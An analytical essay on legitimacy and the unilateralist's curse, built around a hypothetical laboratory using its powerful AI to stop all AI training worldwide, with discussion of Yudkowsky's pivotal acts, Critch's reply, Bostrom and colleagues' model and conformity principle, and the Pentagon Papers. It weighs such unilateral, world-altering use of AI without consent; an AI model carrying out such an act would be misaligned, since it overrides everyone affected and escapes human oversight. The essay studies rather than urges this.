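# Legitimacy and the unilateralist's curse when one actor takes world-altering action

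## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Some actions irreversibly change the situation of everyone on Earth. A single laboratory, company or state can, or may soon be able to, take a few of these actions. Whether it may do so without asking the rest of humanity is partly a question about legitimacy and consent, which political philosophers have debated for centuries, and partly about how far people should trust their own judgement when a mistake would affect everyone. The leading case today comes from people worried about artificial intelligence, who ask whether it would be permissible for someone to end the danger from advanced AI by stopping everyone else's work on it.

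Suppose a laboratory has strong but inconclusive evidence that a rival will launch a new AI within weeks, and believes that this AI would kill everyone. The laboratory could use its own powerful AI, which it believes is safe, to stop all large AI training worldwide, including the rival's, and keep it stopped. Its staff sincerely want what is best for humanity, but no government has authorized them to act, and they have no time to organize anything like a vote. We will call this the shutdown case. We leave the means unspecified and assume that the stop injures nobody, because a plan that killed thousands of people would face an obvious objection on that ground alone, which would obscure the question of who may decide.

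### AGI, the acute risk period and pivotal acts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best of them. People disagree about where either begins, but the shutdown case requires only an AI strong enough to take control away from humanity and another strong enough to stop everybody else's projects.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. The entry *Acute Risk Period* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, uses the phrase more broadly for any time when people can destroy civilization, for instance by nuclear war.

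A pivotal act is a single decisive step that ends the acute risk period, and most people who use the term imagine an actor taking it with powerful AI. A research result that slightly improves humanity's odds would not be pivotal, because the danger would remain. Nor could the laboratory just halt today's training runs, because others would rebuild and start again. Its "act" is a policy that it must enforce for years, against governments as well as companies, which makes the question of its authority much harder than the idea of a single step suggests.

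In a fundraising appeal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, gave its reasons for wanting such an act. It argued that humanity needs a stable period to work out what a good long-run future looks like, and that the acute risk period must end first. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for a careful project to use a limited AGI on a small set of engineering tasks. The large decisions would be left for later, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to turn out catastrophically badly if people made them under strong time pressure.

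This is a more modest ambition than ruling the world and should be judged as such. MIRI listed what the project would need, including tight security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, and said that no existing project met all its conditions. But the appeal has a gap, because nothing on the list concerned the agreement of anyone outside the project.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Critch's reply

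The best-known argument that something this drastic is necessary comes from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*. In outline:

1. The ability to build a world-destroying AI will spread. Two years after the leading actor has it, he expects five others to have it too.
2. Restraint by the leading actors only delays this, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a complete halt across the whole Earth.
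3. Building a weak and therefore safe AI doesn't help, because it does nothing to prevent somebody else from building a strong one.
4. Any act that would prevent this takes so much power that the AI performing it cannot be safe merely through weakness.

He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to carry out a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying the specialized chips that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires.

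The first premise is a forecast. Yudkowsky supports it by pointing to the wide availability of chips and published research, but he offers no measurements. His argument for the fourth is better. If some act were easy enough for a weak AI, people could probably do it now without AI, and they can't, because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want to be stopped. He summarizes this as "There are no pivotal weak acts." But this reasoning is about a small group of worried people. A coalition of major governments has powers that no such group has, and the second premise already allows for a worldwide halt. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that somebody must use a great deal of power, not that a laboratory must.

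The AI researcher Andrew Critch replied within the month in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agrees that no weak act would be enough, and he takes this as a reason not to seek the whole change from one institution. He separates the outcome from the way people reach it. For example, a worldwide system could shut down any computing infrastructure that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each installed parts of it in their own territory. He thinks such a process would be safer because it can proceed piecemeal, but he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

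His most distinctive point is that the intention does damage before anyone acts on it. Other laboratories that learn of the plan will fear that a drastic step will destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to "get there first" with their own version. The planning laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive must then wonder whether one of them will someday turn on the company for the greater good.

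If Critch is right, the laboratory in the shutdown case may have helped cause the emergency it cites. The laboratory took time to acquire its system, and if it spent years preparing to stop everyone else, its rival may be rushing partly for that reason. Someone who considers only the final decision will miss the harm done by that preparation.

But Critch offers no evidence about how strong the effect is. A defender of lone action could accept that it causes fear and racing and still argue that one project is far more likely to succeed than an agreement among all the major powers. In the comments under Critch's post, Yudkowsky replied that the alternative sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would run the worldwide system and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. This is a fair challenge to the example, since countries enforcing rules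 together would still have to coerce those that refused, but it doesn't address the point about fear.

The two positions have since moved closer in one respect. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls for an international ban on further escalation of AI capabilities, with the chips for large AIs kept in a limited number of supervised data centres and states prepared to use force against violators. He considers this acceptable because people can learn the rules in advance and avoid force by following them. MIRI had already adopted an international halt as one of its objectives in 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out possible terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does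 not exist.

Yudkowsky's essay also rejects unlawful violence by individuals, mainly because it would not work, since other researchers and companies would carry on. That seems right about attacks on a person or a building, but it doesn't apply to the shutdown case, where the lone act is stipulated to work. Anyone who thinks the laboratory should still hold back needs another reason, either about its right to decide or about the quality of its judgement.

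### Merits, standing and judgement

Three questions about the laboratory are easy to confuse. The first, the question of justification, is whether the shutdown would be right, no matter who carried it out. The answer depends on things like how dangerous the rival's AI is, how safe the laboratory's own AI is, and what people lose if AI research stops.

Another question is whether this laboratory may make the decision for everyone else. This depends on its standing, meaning whether it is the right party to decide or act on behalf of others, and its legitimacy, meaning its right to decide for others and enforce the decision. Legitimacy also has a sociological sense, people's belief that someone has that right, which a skilled propagandist could produce even if the right did not exist. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, draws the corresponding distinction for states. Good reasons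 for having a state do not by themselves give a particular state the right to rule particular people. Similarly, good reasons for a shutdown do not establish who may impose it.

The remaining question is whether the laboratory's belief is reliable, since even a sincere belief can be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all care only about the common good, and who can each take some step alone. Every agent estimates the value of the step with some error. If each acts on its own estimate, a single overestimate is enough for a bad step to be taken, so the group takes bad steps too often. This is the unilateralist's curse. In the shutdown case, the agent who thinks most highly of the step is likely to be the one most frightened of the rival, or most confident in its own AI. Bostrom and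 colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, so their model covers only errors of judgement, not whether anyone has the right to act.

A few variations on the shutdown case show how the answers come apart:

- The rival's AI really is lethal, and the shutdown saves everyone. But the laboratory relied on one engineer's hunch, and four other laboratories with the same evidence had judged the rival harmless. The act was right on its merits and the judgement behind it was poor.
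- Independent experts examine the evidence and agree with the laboratory. Its belief is now much more trustworthy. It has no more authority over the public than before, much as a surgeon who is right about an operation may still not perform it on a competent patient who refuses.
- An international body, whose authority every state has accepted, orders the shutdown after a careful inquiry. The rival's AI would in fact have been harmless and very useful. Here the right party decided, by a sensible method, and got it wrong.

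A vote among those able to act can reduce the unilateralist's curse without giving them authority over everyone else affected. Suppose five laboratories could each impose the shutdown, and they agree to act only if a majority of the five is in favour. The most alarmed laboratory no longer decides alone, which removes most of the problem that the curse describes, but billions of people will still live under a decision in which they had no part. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two of the three agents who could act are in favour but almost all of the millions of people affected are opposed. They allow that it might be morally better to count the views of everyone affected, but leave the question open.

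Much of the 2022 exchange was about merits. Yudkowsky writes that the few actors with AGI "must" carry out a pivotal act, meaning that survival requires it. He also says he would accept an AGI that performed the task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the realistic alternative is that everyone or nearly everyone dies. If he is right about the alternative, the comparison is hard to fault, but the argument still needs a premise about why he, or a laboratory that agrees with him, may accept that risk on behalf of the billion. Critch's objections are also mostly about consequences, although his worry about property and borders comes closer to the question of standing.

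### What irreversibility and worldwide reach add

Most political decisions can be reversed. Voters can remove a government, and a later parliament can repeal its laws. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result, because they may win the next one. A shutdown that nobody can lift removes that reason and makes errors of judgement more harmful. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also affects reversible steps, though less severely, since people waste resources undoing mistakes or get into a tug-of-war over them.

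A laboratory that can keep AI training stopped can presumably also let it resume, so the shutdown may be reversible, but only by the laboratory. This is better on the merits than a permanent stop, because the laboratory could correct its own error, but it is arguably worse for legitimacy, because everyone else would depend on the laboratory's continuing permission. Some losses would be permanent even if training resumed, such as the deaths of people waiting for a treatment that AI would have found.

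Waiting may be irreversible too, so none of this shows that the laboratory should wait. Yudkowsky stresses that there is no second attempt if the first AI at a dangerous level goes wrong. A mistaken shutdown would at least leave people alive who might one day overturn it, whereas nobody would survive a mistaken decision to wait. I think this is the strongest argument for acting, but it assumes that the laboratory's own AI is as safe as the laboratory believes. If it isn't, using it to carry out the shutdown could kill everyone.

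Worldwide reach also removes the protection of being able to leave. Someone who dislikes a city's rules can sometimes move to another city. Yudkowsky uses this idea to sort dangerous products. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would by default leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he considers it a matter for treaties. He has superintelligence in mind, but a worldwide shutdown has the same reach, so by his reasoning it also seems to be a matter for treaties.

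Many of the people a shutdown would affect have not been born. It could be the reason they exist at all, or it could leave them poorer and sicker than they would otherwise have been, but they cannot vote, object or agree. A rule requiring the actual consent of everyone affected would therefore forbid the shutdown, along with launching the rival's AI and most other decisions with long-lasting effects. If consent is to help determine whether such decisions are legitimate, it has to take some weaker form.

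### The same questions for those who build AGI

The shutdown needs a defence, but so does the AI development it would interrupt. The rival is also about to do something that may be irreversible and would affect everyone, and it has not asked them either. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence. We can ask of each company whether building it is right on the merits, whether the company is entitled to take the risk for everybody, and whether its confidence that the system will be safe deserves trust, given that more worried developers may have held back.

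The answers may differ from those for the shutdown. A developer may have its own government's permission, and it can say that it only risks a harm that the laboratory would impose on purpose. Whether these differences matter has to be argued, since one country's permission is not obviously enough for a risk that falls on all the others. The laboratory in the shutdown case must also justify its own development work, because a system that could stop all large AI training on Earth is itself a very powerful AI, and the laboratory built it before it had anyone's permission to use it.

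## The unilateralist's curse as a mathematical model

The strength of the unilateralist's curse depends on how many agents could take a step alone, how bad the step is, and how widely their estimates of it vary. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas combined these factors in a small model in their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and kept the model in their 2016 article. In one of their examples, each of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

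### The model

Each of N agents can take the step. Its true value, V*, is positive if the step would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, but each agent has an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and have the same cumulative distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent acts if her estimate is above zero, and the step happens if at least one agent acts.

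Suppose the step is bad, so V* is negative. An agent wrongly acts if V* + d > 0, which means that d > −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Let the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and let V* = −1. An agent then acts only if she overestimates the step's value by more than one standard deviation.

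| Agents able to act | Chance that somebody takes the bad step | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.54 |

For twenty nations the chance is 96.8%. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four agents, but the exact figure for four is just under 50%, so it takes five. The discrepancy doesn't affect their argument.

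The last column explains the one before it. The group is biased towards action, even though individual errors average out to zero, because whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. With four agents, that estimate is on average about 1 too high, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look roughly neutral.

By contrast, five agents rarely miss a good step. If V* = +1, they miss it only if all five underestimate its value by more than 1, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

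As N grows, P approaches 1. The working paper notes an exception when errors have a maximum size and the step's harm exceeds it, because no agent can then overestimate the step's value enough to act. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, but members of a small group are still unlikely to take a very bad step. With V* = −3, the chance that at least one of five agents acts is under 1%.

The chance that someone acts depends on how bad the step is relative to the spread of the errors, so it is not necessarily low for catastrophes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that the spread is large for rare disasters, because there is little data and people have to rely on models that disagree. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance that at least one of five agents acts when V* = −1 from 57.8% to 84.2%.

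### Auctions and juries

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and the overpayment probably grows with the number of bidders. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, but its agents want what is best for everyone, whereas a bidder wants a bargain for herself. A bidder also bears her own loss and may learn from it before the next auction, while someone who takes a one-off action whose harms fall on others has much less chance to learn.

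Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. This is consistent with the unilateralist's curse, because a majority vote follows the group's middle opinion. The curse arises when any one member can act alone, so that the group follows its most favourable opinion, which is more likely to be too favourable in a larger group. If the same five agents face a step worth −1, and each judges it correctly 84.1% of the time, a majority gets it wrong in 3.1% of cases, but at least one agent gets it wrong in 57.8%.

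### The spoiler case

Suppose instead that the step needs everyone's cooperation, so that any agent can block it. An agent blocks if V* + d < 0. For a good step, each agent wrongly blocks with probability F(−V*), and the probability that at least one does so is

P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N.

This is the earlier formula with the signs of V* and d reversed, so with symmetric errors the numbers are the same. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If they cared only about the common good and made errors of the size assumed above, they would still block 57.8% of the resolutions worth +1. Real vetoes also reflect national interests, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge.

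Economists had studied both kinds of error decades earlier. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared "polyarchies", where any one member can accept a project, with hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) shows that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. With two evaluators, the systems differ only on projects the evaluators disagree about, so polyarchy does better if the gains from the good projects among these exceed the losses from the bad ones.

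Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions that favour polyarchy more plausible. This is a good reason not to treat every case of lone action as a defect, though a single ruinous project could make polyarchy the worse system.

### Allowing for one's own optimism

An agent who knows she is in a unilateralist situation can do better than act on her raw estimate. Her choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others must have found the action less attractive than she does. She should therefore judge its value using both her own estimate and the fact that everyone else's was too low for them to act. Careful bidders bid below their own estimate of an item's value for the same reason.

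Bostrom and colleagues work this out for agents who all use the same threshold T and act only on estimates above it. They assume that V* itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, known to every agent, and that the errors have the same distribution. If f is the probability density of V*, the best threshold is the T that maximizes

∫ V f(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

the value of the step times the chance that somebody takes it, averaged over all the values it might have. At this T, an agent whose estimate is exactly T, while everyone else's is lower, should expect the step to be worth zero. The threshold is 0 for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

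The working paper also gives a formula for how an agent should update on having the highest estimate, but as printed it averages over every estimate she might have received. This leaves her beliefs about the true value unchanged, because each of N similar agents is equally likely to have the highest estimate whatever the true value is. To update correctly, she has to hold her own estimate fixed. The thresholds are unaffected because they come from the maximization.

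With four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, but it raises the chance that nobody takes a step worth +1 from 0.06% to 6.3%. The thresholds also depend heavily on the prior, which here makes good and bad steps equally common. If the average step were worth −1, even a lone agent would need a threshold of 1.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy they can share, none of them can improve the outcome by changing her own. An individual agent therefore has no reason to depart from the shared threshold. Armstrong adds that the agents could plausibly do better if they could take different roles.

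The proof assumes that the other agents are also cautious. If they aren't, an agent needs to be more cautious, because a naive colleague's inaction is stronger evidence against acting. A naive colleague does nothing only if she estimates the value as negative, while a cautious one may do nothing even if her estimate is slightly positive. In the two-agent example, an agent paired with a naive colleague should raise her threshold from 0.54 to about 0.84.

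The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse depends on the agents being irrational. In its model, each agent receives only a favourable or unfavourable hint, which is correct with a known probability. If everyone acts on favourable hints, an agent's choice is decisive only if all the others received unfavourable ones, so she should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back regardless of their hints, their inaction reveals nothing about those hints, and she should act after all.

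Agents can reduce the curse by acting on a favourable hint only some of the time. With fifteen agents and hints that are 75% accurate, the right frequency is about 15%. The post's title makes this result sound better than it is, because at that frequency the agents still take a bad step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they act naively and under 2% if they vote. As the post acknowledges, rational agents do rather badly without communication.

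### How people behave

The economists Eyster and Rabin proposed a model of bidders who understand an auction except that they neglect the link between what other bidders do and what those bidders know. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) builds on this model. Laboratory results fit Eyster and Rabin's model fairly well. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports mean bids from Holt and Sherman's 1994 experiments. People bid 3.78 when the fully rational bid was about 3 in the case where such neglect should lead to overbidding, and 0.74 instead of about 1 where it should lead to underbidding. Their bids were close to correct where it should make no difference. Firms may do better, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by companies in federal auctions.

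The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information. Participants often imposed it when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when acting looked desirable. The tendency to act too readily was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

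*Unilateralist*, a 2025 student simulation by Baldava, reconstructs one of the games. A group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, and each member receives a private hint whose reliability she knows. By Baldava's approximation, she should require the hint to be about 75% reliable before choosing B in a group of three, 90% in a group of ten and 97% in a group of fifty. People's average threshold barely rises, from 76% in a group of three to 77% in a group of fifty. If these fitted figures are roughly right, people are about cautious enough in very small groups and far too bold in large ones.

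### What changes when the assumptions fail

Agents who read the same research and talk to the same people will share many of their mistakes, which weakens the curse. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five takes a step worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 41%. With perfect correlation it is 15.9%, the same as for a single agent.

But shared errors make the group's verdict worse too. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority of the five is wrong about 11% of the time instead of 3%. Counting votes then overstates how many judgements are independent. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a large majority who all take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement is a single judgement, and a small minority who independently reached a different view may deserve more weight.

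**Unequal information.** The people who know least are the most likely to hold extreme estimates. Suppose four experts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fifth agent has errors with a standard deviation of 2. At least one of the four experts would take a step worth −1 in about 9% of cases. Adding the fifth agent raises this to 37%. But an outlier may also be the one person who has seen a decisive document. The model can't be used to distinguish these cases, and the outlier may not be able to tell which one she is in.

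If agents are generally optimistic about an action's value, even a lone agent will be too ready to act, which is a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism can offset the curse in a small group, but as long as large overestimates remain possible, some agent will eventually make one as the group grows.

If agents have different values, the one who acts may have made no factual mistake and may just care less about the costs. Other people's reluctance is then weaker evidence that she has misjudged the facts, so raising her threshold does less good. An agent who blocks an action may also have different values without being mistaken. In *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024), a project needs several agents' agreement, and the one whose preferences are least favourable to it is pivotal, because anyone who can persuade that agent can persuade the rest. The value of an action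 may also depend on who takes it, so an agent who would carry it out more safely than the others could be right to rate her own attempt more highly.

An agent who reconsiders the step every year, with a new independent error each time, is equivalent to several agents who each decide once. If two agents have five chances each, the probability that at least one takes a step worth −1 is 82.2%, the same as for ten agents with one chance each. Real errors persist from one year to the next, so the true probability would be lower, but it still rises with time.

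However, repetition makes blocking less harmful if supporters can bring a rejected proposal back. When five well-meaning agents each have a veto, a step worth +1 passes on only 42% of attempts. If the agents make new, independent errors each time, that step has about an 81% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, while a step worth −1 still has almost no chance.

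## The principle of conformity and the case for lone action

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the curse. It applies to anyone acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others want. Under the principle, such a person should reduce her likelihood of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if we should expect, in advance, neither too many nor too few initiatives when every agent follows it.

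The principle of conformity is less strict than its name suggests. An agent need not believe what most people believe, and she may still sometimes act alone. She only has to be cautious enough to remove the bias that arises when many people are able to act. The same applies to blocking, so someone with a veto should be slower to use it when others also have one.

### Three ways to comply

The agents can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this takes time, and they may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the disputed step. For example, scientists deciding whether to publish after accidentally making HIV airborne can't consult widely without spreading the secret. The agents may also still disagree after hearing the same facts.

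Another way is for each agent to correct her own belief. Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. But real people start from different priors and seldom know each other's honest estimates. An agent who can't communicate could still raise her threshold for acting, as the previous section described, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation, partly because the value of a real initiative is rarely a single number.

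Their third way leaves beliefs alone. The agent keeps her opinion but defers to the group when deciding whether to act on it, or in their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". The simplest example is a norm under which the tallest person able to take the step decides, and everyone else does nothing. Here is how these methods perform for the five agents of the previous section, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1:

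| Method | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All use the best shared threshold | about 8% | about 5% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If the tallest person decides for the group, wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally likely, so the group no longer leans towards action. A lottery winner or a hereditary monarch would do equally well, provided that everyone else stood aside. A group can therefore eliminate the unilateralist's curse and still decide badly, because nothing protects it from that one person's mistakes.

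### Laws, votes and imagined votes

People are unlikely to accept a rule that the tallest person decides, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest norms that stand a better chance of being accepted. One is to follow existing laws and customs, if doing so generally would lift the curse. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. But many international matters have no relevant law. If each country follows its own laws, the most optimistic country will probably allow the step, and the curse reappears between countries.

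Where institutions fail, agents can press for a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if she predicts a majority in favour.

An imagined vote needs no communication, so it suits an agent who has only days to decide or who must keep her plans secret. It is also the easiest of these norms to abuse, because people may overestimate how many others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues think it would still weaken the curse, as long as the most enthusiastic agents realize they are unusually enthusiastic. Frightened staff at a laboratory who have mostly talked to each other may not realize this.

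### Who should have a vote

Both the real and the imagined vote include only actors able to take the step. These actors are often easy to identify, but whether an actor is able may depend on its opinion of the step. Suppose nine countries consider building equipment to cool the planet. Six conclude that cooling would do harm and build nothing. The other three build the equipment and vote unanimously to use it. The three have followed the norm, although most of the nine were against cooling.

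Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle who should vote. They do mention a reason to exclude some of those able to act. A country that will go ahead whatever the vote's result arguably shouldn't take part, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom.

Who should vote depends on what the vote is for. If the aim is to correct errors, the best voters are well informed and make independent mistakes, whether or not the step affects them. A large electorate doesn't guarantee a good decision in this case. If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time, compared with 97% for the five agents in the table. If each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time. But if the aim is to give people control over what happens to them, the voters should be the people affected,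 even if they know less.

Democratic theorists call the second idea the all-affected principle. It holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce it with a novel in which a billionaire cools the Earth by firing sulphur into the sky from Texas. Even if the whole United States supported him, people elsewhere who faced worse storms as a result would have had no say. Fung and Gray describe several versions of the principle. The philosopher Robert Goodin would give everyone a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Other versions would give people influence in proportion to their stake, or only require decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders.

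The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but he worried about its implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but argues that on this reading the principle can't serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of democratic units. It also points out that rights based on interests need not be equal.

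These are serious difficulties for ordinary politics. They matter less for a step that might kill everyone, because nobody has to decide who counts as affected and each person's life is at stake. Asking everyone would still be difficult in practice.

### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

The choice of electorate matters in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had commissioned this secret 47-volume history of American involvement in Vietnam, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019). Ellsberg first offered the documents to prominent opponents of the war in the Senate, without success, as HISTORY.com recounts in *The New York Times publishes the "Pentagon Papers"* (2009). The *New York Times* began publishing extracts on 13 June 1971.

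Most people with clearance to read the study presumably thought that leaking it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would apparently have had to keep quiet. They suggest that he might have been justified in leaking it if the imagined vote had included outsiders, many of whom might have voted for release.

The polling evidence for this is mixed. Before the Supreme Court ruled in the newspapers' favour on 30 June, Gallup found that 57% of American adults had heard or read about the articles. Of these, 58% said the newspapers had done the right thing and 30% said they had done the wrong thing, so only about a third of all adults both knew of the articles and approved. Answers also varied with the question. *The Polls* (1971), an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports a Harris survey in which 70% agreed that such documents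 should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security, but 58% also agreed that a democracy must tell people the truth about how it got into the war.

Outsiders also can't judge a secret without learning it. In a note to their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way round this when the vote is imagined. The agent supposes that the voters know the secret, and asks whether they would want it released in the actual world, where most people don't know it. Gallup's informed respondents are closer to these imagined voters than Harris's, who were answering a question about any doubtful case. But Gallup's respondents were judging a publication that had already begun, whereas Ellsberg had to predict their opinion beforehand. Neither poll asked the Vietnamese, who had at least as much at stake as Americans.

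Ellsberg's case also shows that silence can be weak evidence. An official might have stayed silent to avoid prison, or because the study exposed decisions he had helped to make. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that many of those who chose not to leak were involved in what the papers revealed. If so, they weren't all judging the common good, and Ellsberg had less reason to take their silence as a sign that he was mistaken. An imagined vote that counts every silent colleague as a "no" would then be biased against the leak.

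### Mavericks and existing pressure to conform

Ellsberg's case is an example of a larger objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved of them, so the principle might have done harm if everyone had followed it. In the 2013 paper, they admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they called such implications embarrassing. The main text of the 2016 article does not mention Galileo.

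"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" responds to the historical case for lone action by suggesting that we may remember its successes more readily than its failures, perhaps because the successes were more extreme but less frequent. This doesn't settle much, since rare but enormous successes could still outweigh many small failures. A better reply is that the curse may have offset other pressures that made people too timid, so lone action could have been beneficial on balance even though the curse is real.

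The 2013 paper also included a reply about luck that does not appear in the later article. A gambler can win on a foolish bet, and centuries of defiance in science may amount to one large bet on innovation that happened to pay off. This is logically possible, but the same reply could explain away almost any record of success. To take it seriously, we would need separate evidence that the bet was unwise when people made it.

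If past mavericks were lucky, we should adopt the principle now, but if they were offsetting excessive deference that still exists, adopting it could make things worse. The 2013 paper compares the second case to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that people still defer to the group. Its author cites reflexive conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and concludes that applying the principle of conformity indiscriminately would further slow progress. Where special caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the author thinks people already understand the dangers and recommends arguing about specific harms.

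Bostrom and colleagues answer part of this by noting that scientists now win prizes for originality, so any bias against independence in science may be weak. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, players acted too readily more often than too timidly, though they weren't risking their careers. The principle is also narrower than the post suggests, because it covers only situations where one person can act for a whole group. Another commenter replies that past inventors mostly affected the timing of events, whereas a single invention may now determine whether humanity survives. If that is right, the success of past mavericks is weak evidence about the next one.

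The slogan about defying in thought depends on people being able to defer in action without losing the habit of thinking for themselves. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can. Groups need independent judgement only occasionally, when a settled routine stops working, but members have to maintain it all the time. The paper argues that an ordinary desire for approval can sustain either a questioning culture or an unintended trap in which everyone conforms. A group that praises deference may therefore have fewer independent opinions behind its votes than it thinks.

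### Powerful groups and working institutions

The 2013 paper also included the objection that the principle could help groups that are already powerful act together. The main text of the 2016 article omits this objection, but keeps the Ellsberg example and moves it under the historical record. In the 2013 paper's example, several mafia bosses form a cartel that any one of them can destroy by withdrawing. The public is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best. But the bosses may sincerely believe that they serve the common good, in which case following the principle would mean staying. Giving their victims a vote would solve the problem, but under the norms Bostrom and colleagues state, only those able to act are consulted.

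In his 2016 response to "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", Armstrong accepts the paper's argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions usually contain the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs' ideas are probably as bad as other people think, but society benefits when they try.

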